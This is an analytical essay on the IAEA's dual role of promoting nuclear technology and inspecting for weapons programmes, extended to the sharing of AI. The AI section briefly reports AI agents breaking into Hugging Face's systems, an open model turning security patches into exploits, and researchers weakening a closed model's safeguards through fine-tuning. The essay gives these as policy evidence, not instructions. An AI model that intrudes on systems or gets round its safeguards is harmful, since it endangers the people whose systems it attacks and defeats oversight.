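In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. It also asked states to send design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. Previously, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished.

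The staff then drew up a larger plan, called "Programme 93 + 2" because they began it in 1993 and hoped to finish in two years. Some of its measures needed no new legal authority. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces in places they already visited and send the cloths to a laboratory, which could find microscopic particles of uranium and measure their enrichment level. This method later helped expose undeclared enrichment work in Iran.

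The other measures became the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must describe every building on a nuclear site, report fuel-cycle research even when no nuclear material is involved, and declare where it makes items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to list its laboratories at Tuwaitha and let inspectors in, and omitting them would have been a further violation.

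Some of the strongest objections to the plan came from Western governments. According to Fischer, they complained that it was too intrusive and ignored constitutional protections for privacy and private property. This is further evidence that countries with large nuclear industries had their own reasons to limit inspection, whether or not they received aid.

None of the reforms reduced the promotional programme, so the Agency could improve its inspections without giving up promotion. But the reforms did not remove all its caution. When Syria refused to let inspectors return to the bombed site at Dair Alzour in 2008, the Agency did not demand a special inspection, although the rules allowed one.

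### The case for keeping the jobs together

Fischer calls the opposition between promotion and regulation a "fundamentally false dichotomy". He points out that most promotion consists of work such as controlling cattle disease, which gives nobody a reason to overlook a bomb programme. The Agency's nuclear power work took less than 2.6 per cent of its regular budget in 1996. Much of its advice to developing countries was to train staff and prepare laws, but to wait before investing. Similarly, Hibbs describes an East African delegation that arrived at a 2006 seminar planning to have a nuclear power station in ten years and left thinking it would need thirty.

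Budget shares do not settle whether the promotional role weakened safeguards, because a Director General can promote nuclear power at little cost by making speeches. Fischer also claims that the staff were ready to inspect much more strictly and that governments held them back. The North Korean case supports this claim, but he offers little evidence from the years before 1991.

Defenders also point out that inspection and assistance have separate departments, two of the six listed in NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021). The Agency gave nuclear safety its own department in 1996. An inspector therefore does not report to the manager of an aid project, but the Director General still has to weigh good relations with a government against confronting it over access.

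The argument that promotion gives the Agency technical knowledge is more persuasive. An inspector must know what a centrifuge plant looks like and which equipment has no peaceful use, and the Agency can draw on specialists from across the nuclear field. Assistance also brings staff into a country's laboratories and gives the safeguards department records of its equipment and scientists. These contacts may provide useful information, but they did not expose Iraq's programme.

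Lawrence Scheinman, an American political scientist who wrote a history of the Agency in the 1980s, defended combining promotion with safeguards, arguing that assistance gives most members a stake in an organisation whose inspections they might otherwise resent. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, thinks the main threat to impartiality comes from the Agency's dependence on powerful members rather than from its promotional role. He told Gevorgyan (2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*) that, as at other international bodies, the most powerful members pay for the Agency and are prepared to use their influence.

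### Why countries separate the regulator from the promoter

National governments have mostly decided that one body should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1974, when Congress abolished it. Critics had accused the Commission of playing down doubts about reactor safety, including doubts that emergency cooling systems would work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and research and promotion went to what later became the Department of Energy. Leventhal had worked on the 1974 law as a Senate aide, and Gilinsky was one of the new commission's first members.

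The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made the principle international. Article 8 requires each party to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The IAEA is the convention's secretariat but does not itself meet the standard that the convention sets for states.

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is limited because the Commission decided whether reactors could operate, so its leniency could directly endanger the public. The IAEA does not license reactors and cannot shut them down. In the 1970s it gave up its early aim of checking compliance with safety standards, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident, powerful members defeated a proposal to commit states to hosting safety reviews.

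A formal requirement to separate regulation from promotion is not enough. Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, yet its main nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan set up a more independent regulator in 2012.

In 1995 the American Bar Association proposed a similar break-up of the IAEA into separate international bodies for energy, safety and arms control. It argued that promoting nuclear power had probably made the Agency less serious about safety. Fischer replied that the Association gave no facts to support this, and that the plan would require rewriting several treaties. He also said that no member government had ever proposed such a change.

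### The agreement with the World Health Organization

Campaigners also say that a 1959 agreement gives the IAEA a veto over the World Health Organization's (WHO) research on radiation. The agreement requires each body to consult the other before starting work in which the other may have a substantial interest, with the aim of settling the matter "by mutual agreement". WHO replies that it has similar agreements with other UN bodies and that this one expressly preserves its right to carry out health work of every kind. The text supports WHO, although a duty to consult could still discourage its officials from challenging the IAEA.

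The dispute is mostly about Chernobyl. In 2005, a group that included the IAEA, WHO and the three worst-affected countries estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 people. This figure covered only the roughly 600,000 people who had received the highest doses, but the press release opened by presenting it as the total. The following year, Greenpeace put the number of fatal cancers at about 93,000. The estimates differ partly because Greenpeace counted more people and partly because it made different assumptions about small doses, whose effects are too small to measure directly.

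Critics can fairly complain about the press release's presentation. But the 1959 agreement did not stop WHO's own cancer research agency from publishing an estimate in 2006 of about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, four times the figure in the press release.

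## Did assistance win developing states' support for safeguards?

Assistance has given developing states a reason to belong to the IAEA and to keep voting for its budget. There is much less evidence that it persuaded them to accept inspections. Most accepted comprehensive safeguards as part of joining the NPT, and security concerns, superpower pressure and access to foreign fuel explain that decision better than the Agency's aid does.

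Defenders of the dual mandate often describe an exchange in which poorer states accepted inspection and got help in return. If so, the negotiating record should show developing states asking for help and offering to accept inspection in return. Countries that received more help should have accepted safeguards sooner, and countries that refused inspection should have received less. Support for safeguards should also weaken when funding for assistance falls short. The claim is doubtful if many states took the help but refused inspection, or accepted inspection for reasons unrelated to aid.

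### The bargaining over Article IV

The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft of the NPT in 1965, neither with an article on peaceful nuclear energy. Developing states did not at first make such an article their main demand. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Mexico, mostly wanted the nuclear powers to limit their own arsenals. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles for the treaty. They called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and for progress towards disarmament, but did not mention assistance.

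Peaceful uses had become a major issue by 1967, as governments saw how much the treaty might restrict civilian industry. West Germany and Japan worried about their reactor makers. Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to set off "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Mexico then proposed that states able to help others be required to do so. The superpowers accepted a softer version in January 1968. That May, they added the exchange of equipment and materials, and the reference to the needs of developing areas.

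Developing states asked for help and got a promise of it, but not obviously in exchange for accepting inspection. Mexico had already agreed to IAEA safeguards in February 1967, when it signed the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Article IV of the NPT makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy depend on Articles I and II, which ban the spread of weapons, and not on Article III, which requires safeguards. Article III mentions Article IV only to require that inspection not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

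The historian Jonathan Hunt argues in his dissertation, *Into the bargain*, that states without nuclear weapons had real influence because the treaty needed broad consent to be legitimate. His book *The Nuclear Club* lists the right to peaceful technology as one of several terms, alongside regional weapon-free zones and a promise by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Help with nuclear energy was therefore one part of the deal, and many delegations wanted other parts more.

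Article IV also did not win over the developing states that cared most about nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including Brazil and India. Brazil did not join the treaty until thirty years later, and India has still not joined.

### Who would pay for the inspectors?

The NPT required safeguards but did not settle their details or their cost. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board set up a committee, open to all members, to write a standard agreement, and the committee finished in March 1971. The industrial countries had the most to inspect, so they did most of the bargaining over what inspectors could see.

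Developing states gained more on the question of who would pay for safeguards. Some governments thought the nuclear-weapon states should pay, since the treaty exempted them from inspection. Others thought each inspected country should pay for its own inspections. The committee chose to spread the cost across all members through the regular budget, using a formula that protected poorer members from most of the increase. The General Conference adopted the formula in 1971, and members argued about this "shielding" for decades.

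The formula was an inducement, but it only reduced what developing states paid for safeguards and brought them no extra assistance. Members later linked growth in the safeguards and assistance budgets. That deal makes sense because treaties oblige states to accept inspectors, while the size of the safeguards budget is always open to negotiation. Financial votes require a two-thirds majority, so developing states can block a budget if enough of them vote together. Assistance gives them a reason to fund an inspectorate big enough to do its job, but it does not win their consent to inspection itself.

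### Security, pressure and fuel

Many countries had good reasons to join the NPT without any promise of aid. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, cites Sweden as a case in which the treaty's own terms were enough to persuade a country to join.

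Verdier models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. A country accepts if

a + d ≥ z − c

where *a* is the reward for joining, *d* is the penalty for staying out, *z* is what nuclear weapons would be worth in its rivalry with a neighbour, and *c* is the cost of building them. Suppose that the weapons would be worth 10 units to a country and cost 8. Rewards and penalties worth 2 are then enough. If a dangerous rivalry raises the value of the weapons to 50, the rewards and penalties must be worth 42. A country at peace may need no reward at all. The model suggests that a modest aid programme can tip the decision only for countries that were nearly willing to join anyway.

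Verdier's closest example of exchanging help for restraint is a group of countries that ratified the treaty quickly, including Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco. Signing would secure American fuel for research reactors they had or planned. But he thinks some such countries would have given up the weapons option for much less. The fuel came from the United States, not the IAEA's technical cooperation (TC) programme. In the early years, a country could buy the fuel without joining the treaty if it accepted safeguards on the plant concerned. The two superpowers, which then supplied nearly all the world's nuclear fuel, later closed this loophole by demanding safeguards on everything.

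Countries with stronger reasons to want a bomb needed more than the treaty offered. NATO members and the Soviet Union's allies had a superpower's protection. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s. The United States stopped the deal by threatening to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its forces in South Korea.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers worked together to coerce the few governments that still wanted weapons, and could do so only because most other states complied voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman tested this theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to obey it, and found support for it. Julia Macdonald, in a set of reviews that Maddux (2017) introduces in *Article Review Forum 68*, explains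 that in this theory most states complied because they preferred the treaty to a world full of nuclear powers, so the theory does not rely on aid to explain their compliance.

Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, doubts part of Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers cooperated. They trace the cooperation to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China. Nuti puts more weight on the Soviet Union's catching up in nuclear strength and its fear of West Germany. Neither explanation makes aid any more important.

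Kaplow (2014) argues that another reason states restrain themselves is that they expect others to do the same, so their compliance depends on how well the system has worked so far. His data on NPT violations strongly support this. If he is right, inspectors may help a developing country most by giving it some assurance that its neighbours are complying.

### Making the treaty permanent in 1995

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. Developing states would never again have so much leverage, because the duty to accept safeguards under the treaty would end if the treaty did. In May 1995 they agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely.

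Developing states got some promises about peaceful uses in return. The conference agreed in its principles that non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, especially developing ones, should have preferential treatment, and that the IAEA should have enough resources for technical cooperation as well as safeguards. But the principles did not set an amount or oblige any donor to pay.

The concessions that settled the treaty's extension were about subjects other than aid. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its nuclear bombs, proposed stronger reviews of the treaty and a set of disarmament goals. Arab governments, led by Egypt, obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies had also lobbied governments for two years. Venezuela's chief delegate, who had favoured a limited extension, resigned when his government changed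 sides. Indonesia and a few others preferred a series of 25-year extensions, which would have preserved their leverage. Developing states settled for a vague promise of aid, which suggests that aid was not their main reason for supporting the extension.

### Who has adopted the Additional Protocol?

The Additional Protocol is a better test than the NPT because it is voluntary and concerns only inspection. Both aid recipients and rich donors were among the first to accept it. According to van Moyland (1998), in *Progress on Protocols*, seven non-nuclear-weapon states had signed protocols by June 1998, including Australia, Armenia, the Philippines and Uruguay. That month the Board approved protocols for 15 more: Canada, Ghana and the 13 in the European Union.

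Many more developing countries followed. In June 2026, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, counted 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA had counted 138 a year earlier, and Guinea and Somalia account for the increase. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 188 states without nuclear weapons. Its end-of-2024 figures, updated for the states that have joined since, leave about 46 with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, and two, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan, with neither.

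After adoption, the Agency must still study the whole country before it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still working on 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The theory of an exchange predicts the high uptake, but Verdier's model predicts it even without one. Guinea and Somalia have almost nothing for inspectors to find, so the Protocol requires little of them beyond paperwork. Countries with substantial nuclear programmes are a better test, and several of these accept the Agency's help but refuse the Protocol.

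Brazil, which agreed a new plan for assistance with the Agency in 2025, is one of them. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out further obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It also wants to keep its centrifuge design secret, is developing a submarine reactor, and points out that it and Argentina already inspect each other. Egypt, another regular recipient, refuses to go further while Israel remains outside the NPT. Neither government has said that more aid would change its mind.

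Developing countries do not all share this view. Hiroshima for Peace's *Cooperation with the IAEA* records that South Africa has adopted the Protocol and calls it "indispensable" for checking that a country has no undeclared material, though it agrees that adopting it is voluntary. But attempts to make the Protocol compulsory have failed. When governments negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, Sweden proposed requiring it. The others rejected the idea, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018), even though every state joining the treaty would be promising to have no such weapons.

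Suppliers have had some success in getting states to adopt the Protocol, where aid has not. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to adopt it and to forgo enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation. Australia sells uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they have adopted the Protocol. Since 2011 the main exporters have also expected buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to have adopted it, with an exception for regional inspection systems that suits Argentina and Brazil. These conditions work on countries that want to buy a reactor or its fuel, because the seller can refuse. The TC programme cannot set such conditions, since its staff believe they have no right to ask for the Protocol.

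### Help without the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel have all received technical cooperation from the IAEA without joining the NPT, so a government deciding whether to join had no reason to fear losing the Agency's aid if it stayed out. This counts against the view that assistance was the reward for accepting safeguards.

Developing states accept inspectors at particular sites, sometimes in direct exchange for assistance. Pakistan's 1968 deal for the Kanupp reactor is one of the clearest recorded examples, but it covered only that reactor, and Pakistan later built its nuclear weapons at other sites.

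Hibbs reports that a few states even gave up future projects on principle rather than accept the tighter conditions the Board placed on assistance in 1979.

Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of whether technical cooperation (TC) makes a country more likely to ratify safeguards agreements or to support the Agency's inspectors in votes. Such a study would be hard to do because few non-recipients remain for comparison. By Hibbs's figures, the share of states that received funding rose from 20 per cent in 1980 to nearly 100 per cent in 1990. The Vienna Group of Ten (2024), a group of mostly Western states, counts 146 members that have taken part in TC. Researchers could compare larger and smaller recipients instead, but most of the money goes to moderately developed countries, which also tend to have more nuclear facilities and more reason to resist inspection. The years around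 1980, when the aid spread quickly, might offer a fairer test.

### What developing states say they were promised

In its statements, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, describes peaceful nuclear technology as a right under Article IV and help in obtaining it as a duty of the states that have it. It does not usually describe assistance as something given in exchange for accepting inspections. A government that takes this view has no reason to feel it owes the Agency anything in return.

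The Movement's main complaint is that exporters impose "undue restrictions" on trade in nuclear material and equipment, even when the buyer has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. It also resents the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 decision to let India buy reactors and fuel without such safeguards. India, which is outside the treaty, got better terms than many states had expected to get by joining. Exporters can answer that Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while under the same kind of safeguards.

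The complaint suggests that there was an exchange, but a different one from what defenders of the dual mandate describe. Developing states believed they were accepting inspection in return for access to a market. The TC programme is a small part of that market and has never included the most sensitive technology. States that think the exporters changed this bargain are reluctant to enter another, which helps to explain their resistance to new inspection rules. *Hiroshima Report 2018* quotes a call for a "clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures", which is the Movement's usual position on the Additional Protocol.

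### The conference and the votes of 2026

The five-yearly conference to review the NPT ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time running. None of the three failures was over assistance. The dispute in 2015 was about a weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that this time the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected. Iran also objected because negotiators had dropped a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

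Developing states' complaints at the conference were mostly about security, though the lack of any quarrel over assistance could mean that it was working. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa joined Ireland and New Zealand in blaming the nuclear-weapon states for showing too little flexibility on disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement had also nominated Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice presidents, a largely ceremonial post, less than a year after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

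Board votes measure support for the inspectors more directly. The table shows six votes on Iran. The Board has 35 members, but its membership changes from year to year, and one or two members sometimes do not vote.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2005 | Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
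| June 2025 | Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Board demanded complete information about Iran's enriched uranium and all the access inspectors needed to check it. By then the Agency had been unable to verify the stock for a year. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that three months later the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Support rose between 2025 and 2026 even though the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund had stopped growing. Iran's obstruction of inspectors probably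 explains more of the rise than any change in aid.

Russia, China and Niger cast the three votes against both resolutions in 2026. Niger was one of Africa's largest recipients of TC in 2024, but its military government, which took power in 2023, has moved closer to Russia. One vote proves little, but Niger's is the opposite of what a donor would expect if assistance won support. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reported that Iran, Russia and China issued a joint statement before the June vote. The statement defended Iran with the language of Article IV, citing every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

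India's votes in 2005 and 2006 show what it takes for nuclear help to influence a government. In July 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade, which it had denied the country for decades. India voted against Iran that September. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi warned publicly that Congress would reject the deal unless India voted against Iran again, which it did the next month. India may have had other reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb. But the American offer was large, India could get it nowhere else, and the United States could still withdraw it. The IAEA's assistance is small and open to every member, and the Agency cannot withdraw it over a country's votes.

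## Can the benefits be shared without the dangerous capability?

Most of what the IAEA gives away can't be used to make a bomb. Separability is the extent to which a supplier can provide a useful application without also providing a dangerous capability. It is high for a radiotherapy machine and close to zero for an enrichment plant. The benefits of AI vary as widely in separability, but many of the most valuable come from general-purpose models, in which the same skill is often both useful and dangerous.

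### From hospital sources to enrichment plants

Radiation sources for medicine and farming are the easiest nuclear benefit to separate from weapons capability. Cobalt-60, which some hospitals use to treat cancer, cannot sustain a chain reaction, so it does not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. It still has to be guarded, because a thief could scatter it to contaminate a street. The supplier also keeps some control, because cobalt-60 loses half its strength in a little over five years and the hospital must then buy more.

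A small research reactor for training students makes hardly any plutonium, while a large one can make enough for a bomb every year or so, as India's did. Some older research reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, which is itself bomb material.

A large power reactor makes roughly 250 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than any research reactor. Yet it can be the safer export if the fuel is imported. A country without a reprocessing plant cannot extract the plutonium, and operators of the most common type of power reactor must shut it down to change the fuel, which inspectors can easily see. The supplier can also stop deliveries, and it can take the spent fuel back, as Russia does at Bushehr.

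The benefits of enrichment and reprocessing plants can hardly be separated from the dangerous capability, because the same equipment makes reactor fuel and bomb material. European suppliers have sold centrifuges to France and the United States as "black boxes", which the buyer's staff may run but not open. This stops the buyer from copying the design, but a government could still seize the plant and use it to make weapons material.

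### How much of the work is in the fuel?

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units needed is:

effort = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. V is a standard function of that share, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]. It equals 1.758 at 90 per cent, 2.924 at 4 per cent, 4.869 for natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and 5.771 at 0.3 per cent, a common level for waste.

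Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium in two steps. It first turns 244.40 kilograms of natural uranium into 27.15 kilograms of 4 per cent reactor fuel and 217.25 kilograms of waste:

27.15 × 2.924 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 244.40 × 4.869 ≈ 143 SWU

It then enriches the fuel to 90 per cent. This leaves 26.15 kilograms at the natural level, which can go back to the start:

1 × 1.758 + 26.15 × 4.869 − 27.15 × 2.924 ≈ 50 SWU

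The first step therefore takes 143 of the 193 units, or 74 per cent, which is the textbook figure of about three quarters of the work being done by reactor grade. The share depends on how the plant runs, and falls to about two thirds if the second step strips its leftovers down to 0.3 per cent.

An enrichment plant that would take a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb (25 kilograms) from natural uranium would take about three months if it started with reactor fuel. It would use some 680 kilograms of fuel, and the LEU Bank holds nearly 90 times that much. Supplying fuel from the bank is safe only if the recipient has no enrichment plant or if inspectors monitor the one it has. Whether the benefits can be shared without the dangerous capability therefore depends on what the recipient already owns as well as on what the supplier sends.

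### What each kind of AI sharing gives away

A supplier can share AI in at least five ways. The table runs roughly from the narrowest capability to the broadest.

| What the supplier shares | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier monitor its use? | Can the recipient copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted | Only the application, if installed locally |
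| Hosted access to a model | Yes | Yes | Partly, by training another model on its answers |
| Open weights | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Compute | Yes, if rented; rarely, if sold | Partly | No |
| Skill in training frontier models | No | No | Yes, by teaching others |

A finished application, such as a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, is the closest AI equivalent of a radiotherapy machine. If it uses a model trained only to read X-rays, someone who steals it gains only that ability. But many new applications are a little software added to a general-purpose model, so a supplier who shares one is also sharing access to that model.

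With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this lets the developer detect misuse, improve its safeguards as people find weaknesses, choose its users and withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these options.

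The recipient may see the same arrangement as a weakness. Its data goes to a foreign company, which can change the model or switch it off. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American developer, says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, only a year after its release. A health ministry that builds its services on such a model has much less assurance than a country would accept when buying a reactor. Open weights remove this worry because the ministry can keep its copy.

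Compute is easier to control than model weights but has more possible uses. Unlike weights, chips can't be downloaded, and a supplier that rents out time on its own machines can end the rental, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries. But the same chips can train a model to forecast crops or to attack computer networks. Demand for shared compute would be high. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud-computing regions, and only 30 of these offer the chips AI needs.

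Skill is the hardest benefit to take back, because an engineer who has learned to train a frontier model can do it again for another employer. The IAEA never found a good way to supervise what its former trainees did.

### Why general-purpose models separate badly

A nuclear programme treats cancer and enriches uranium in separate facilities, but a general-purpose AI model has a single set of weights, in which medical and weapons knowledge are not stored separately. When Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement could share "safe and responsible applications", they assume that a supplier can distinguish these from other applications.

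Computer security is the clearest case, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model could see from the fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Yet an earlier version, GLM-5.2, helped Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

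Developers can partly separate the benefits from the dangerous capability during training, for instance by leaving out detailed material on dangerous pathogens. This might work where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few customers need it. It is much less promising for computer security, because a model that can write software well will also be able to identify how it fails.

### One model with different safeguards

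Some developers give different users different levels of access because they cannot easily separate a model's useful capabilities from its dangerous ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026, and TecAdmin describes them as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone may buy Fable, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to business customers who use it through a security product.

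OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions.

These limits make misuse harder, but a late 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which Gomes cites, found that sophisticated attackers often get past current defences. He also cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply weakened a closed model's safeguards by using the developer's own customisation service. The developer can at least respond by closing the account or repairing the safeguard.

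Tiered access also fails if someone steals the weights even once. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop organised criminals or disloyal staff. Security may have improved since.

The limits also hinder honest users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did, so the earlier version evidently blocked some useful work. A company also decides which organisations count as verified, and a hospital or security agency in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than an American bank, even if its need is greater.

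### How long does withholding last?

Keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities until someone publishes a comparable one. Recent estimates of the delay range from three to eight months.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly from the estimate of about three months that Epoch gave in October 2025.

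The lag in cyber skills seems to be longer. In July 2026 AISI estimated it at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was well below the best closed American models.

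AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. But it warned that they might not match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. In October Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using its own tests and the newer GLM-5.3. The most recent estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind in December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

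All of these numbers depend heavily on the tests. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch's estimate of four months could be nearly eight. The same analysis notes that testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse, which would overstate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that both CAISI and Epoch use simple test set-ups, without the tools that models are trained to work with.

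Even eight months is a short time for an international agency. The IAEA's own projects take more than a year to plan, and several generations of open models could appear in that time. Withholding a frontier model gives defenders time, which AISI thinks they should use to find and repair weaknesses. But withholding a model cannot limit a capability to a few actors for decades, as restrictions on enrichment technology partly did.

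A short lag also makes last year's models a poor reward for joining an agreement, since any government can download something similar. But the lag will stay short only if companies near the frontier keep publishing their weights. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open models, released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights.

### For and against open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for openness from the perspective of countries that cannot train their own models. With open weights, they can adapt a model to local needs and run a smaller version on ordinary servers. If rich countries restrict such models, he expects users to turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI, and the danger would be much the same.

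His best argument is that model weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code.

His evidence that restriction moves the danger elsewhere is thinner. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited public AI tools. Those staff were breaking office rules, so the survey is weak evidence of what a ministry or a criminal group would do if nobody published frontier weights. Copying is also a problem only after someone has released a model, so withholding one does not depend on policing copies, provided that nobody steals it.

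Gomes's proposal also preserves less openness than his title suggests. He proposes that the most capable models run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. Those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so his proposal protects openness mainly for models below the frontier.

People who work on computer security disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a strong open model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's company depends on open models, but its defence in July supports his view. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos,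 because the attack was ready before ordinary users had the fix.

Low prices help a school or clinic that uses AI models, but they also help a criminal who wants to try an attack a thousand times. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The balance probably differs by field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. That favours publishing most models, withholding those that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and delaying those with unusual cyber skills until defenders have had time to use them. Current policy does not follow this approach. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber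 risk but so far leaves out open ones, even though nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

### Are chips the counterpart to fissile material?

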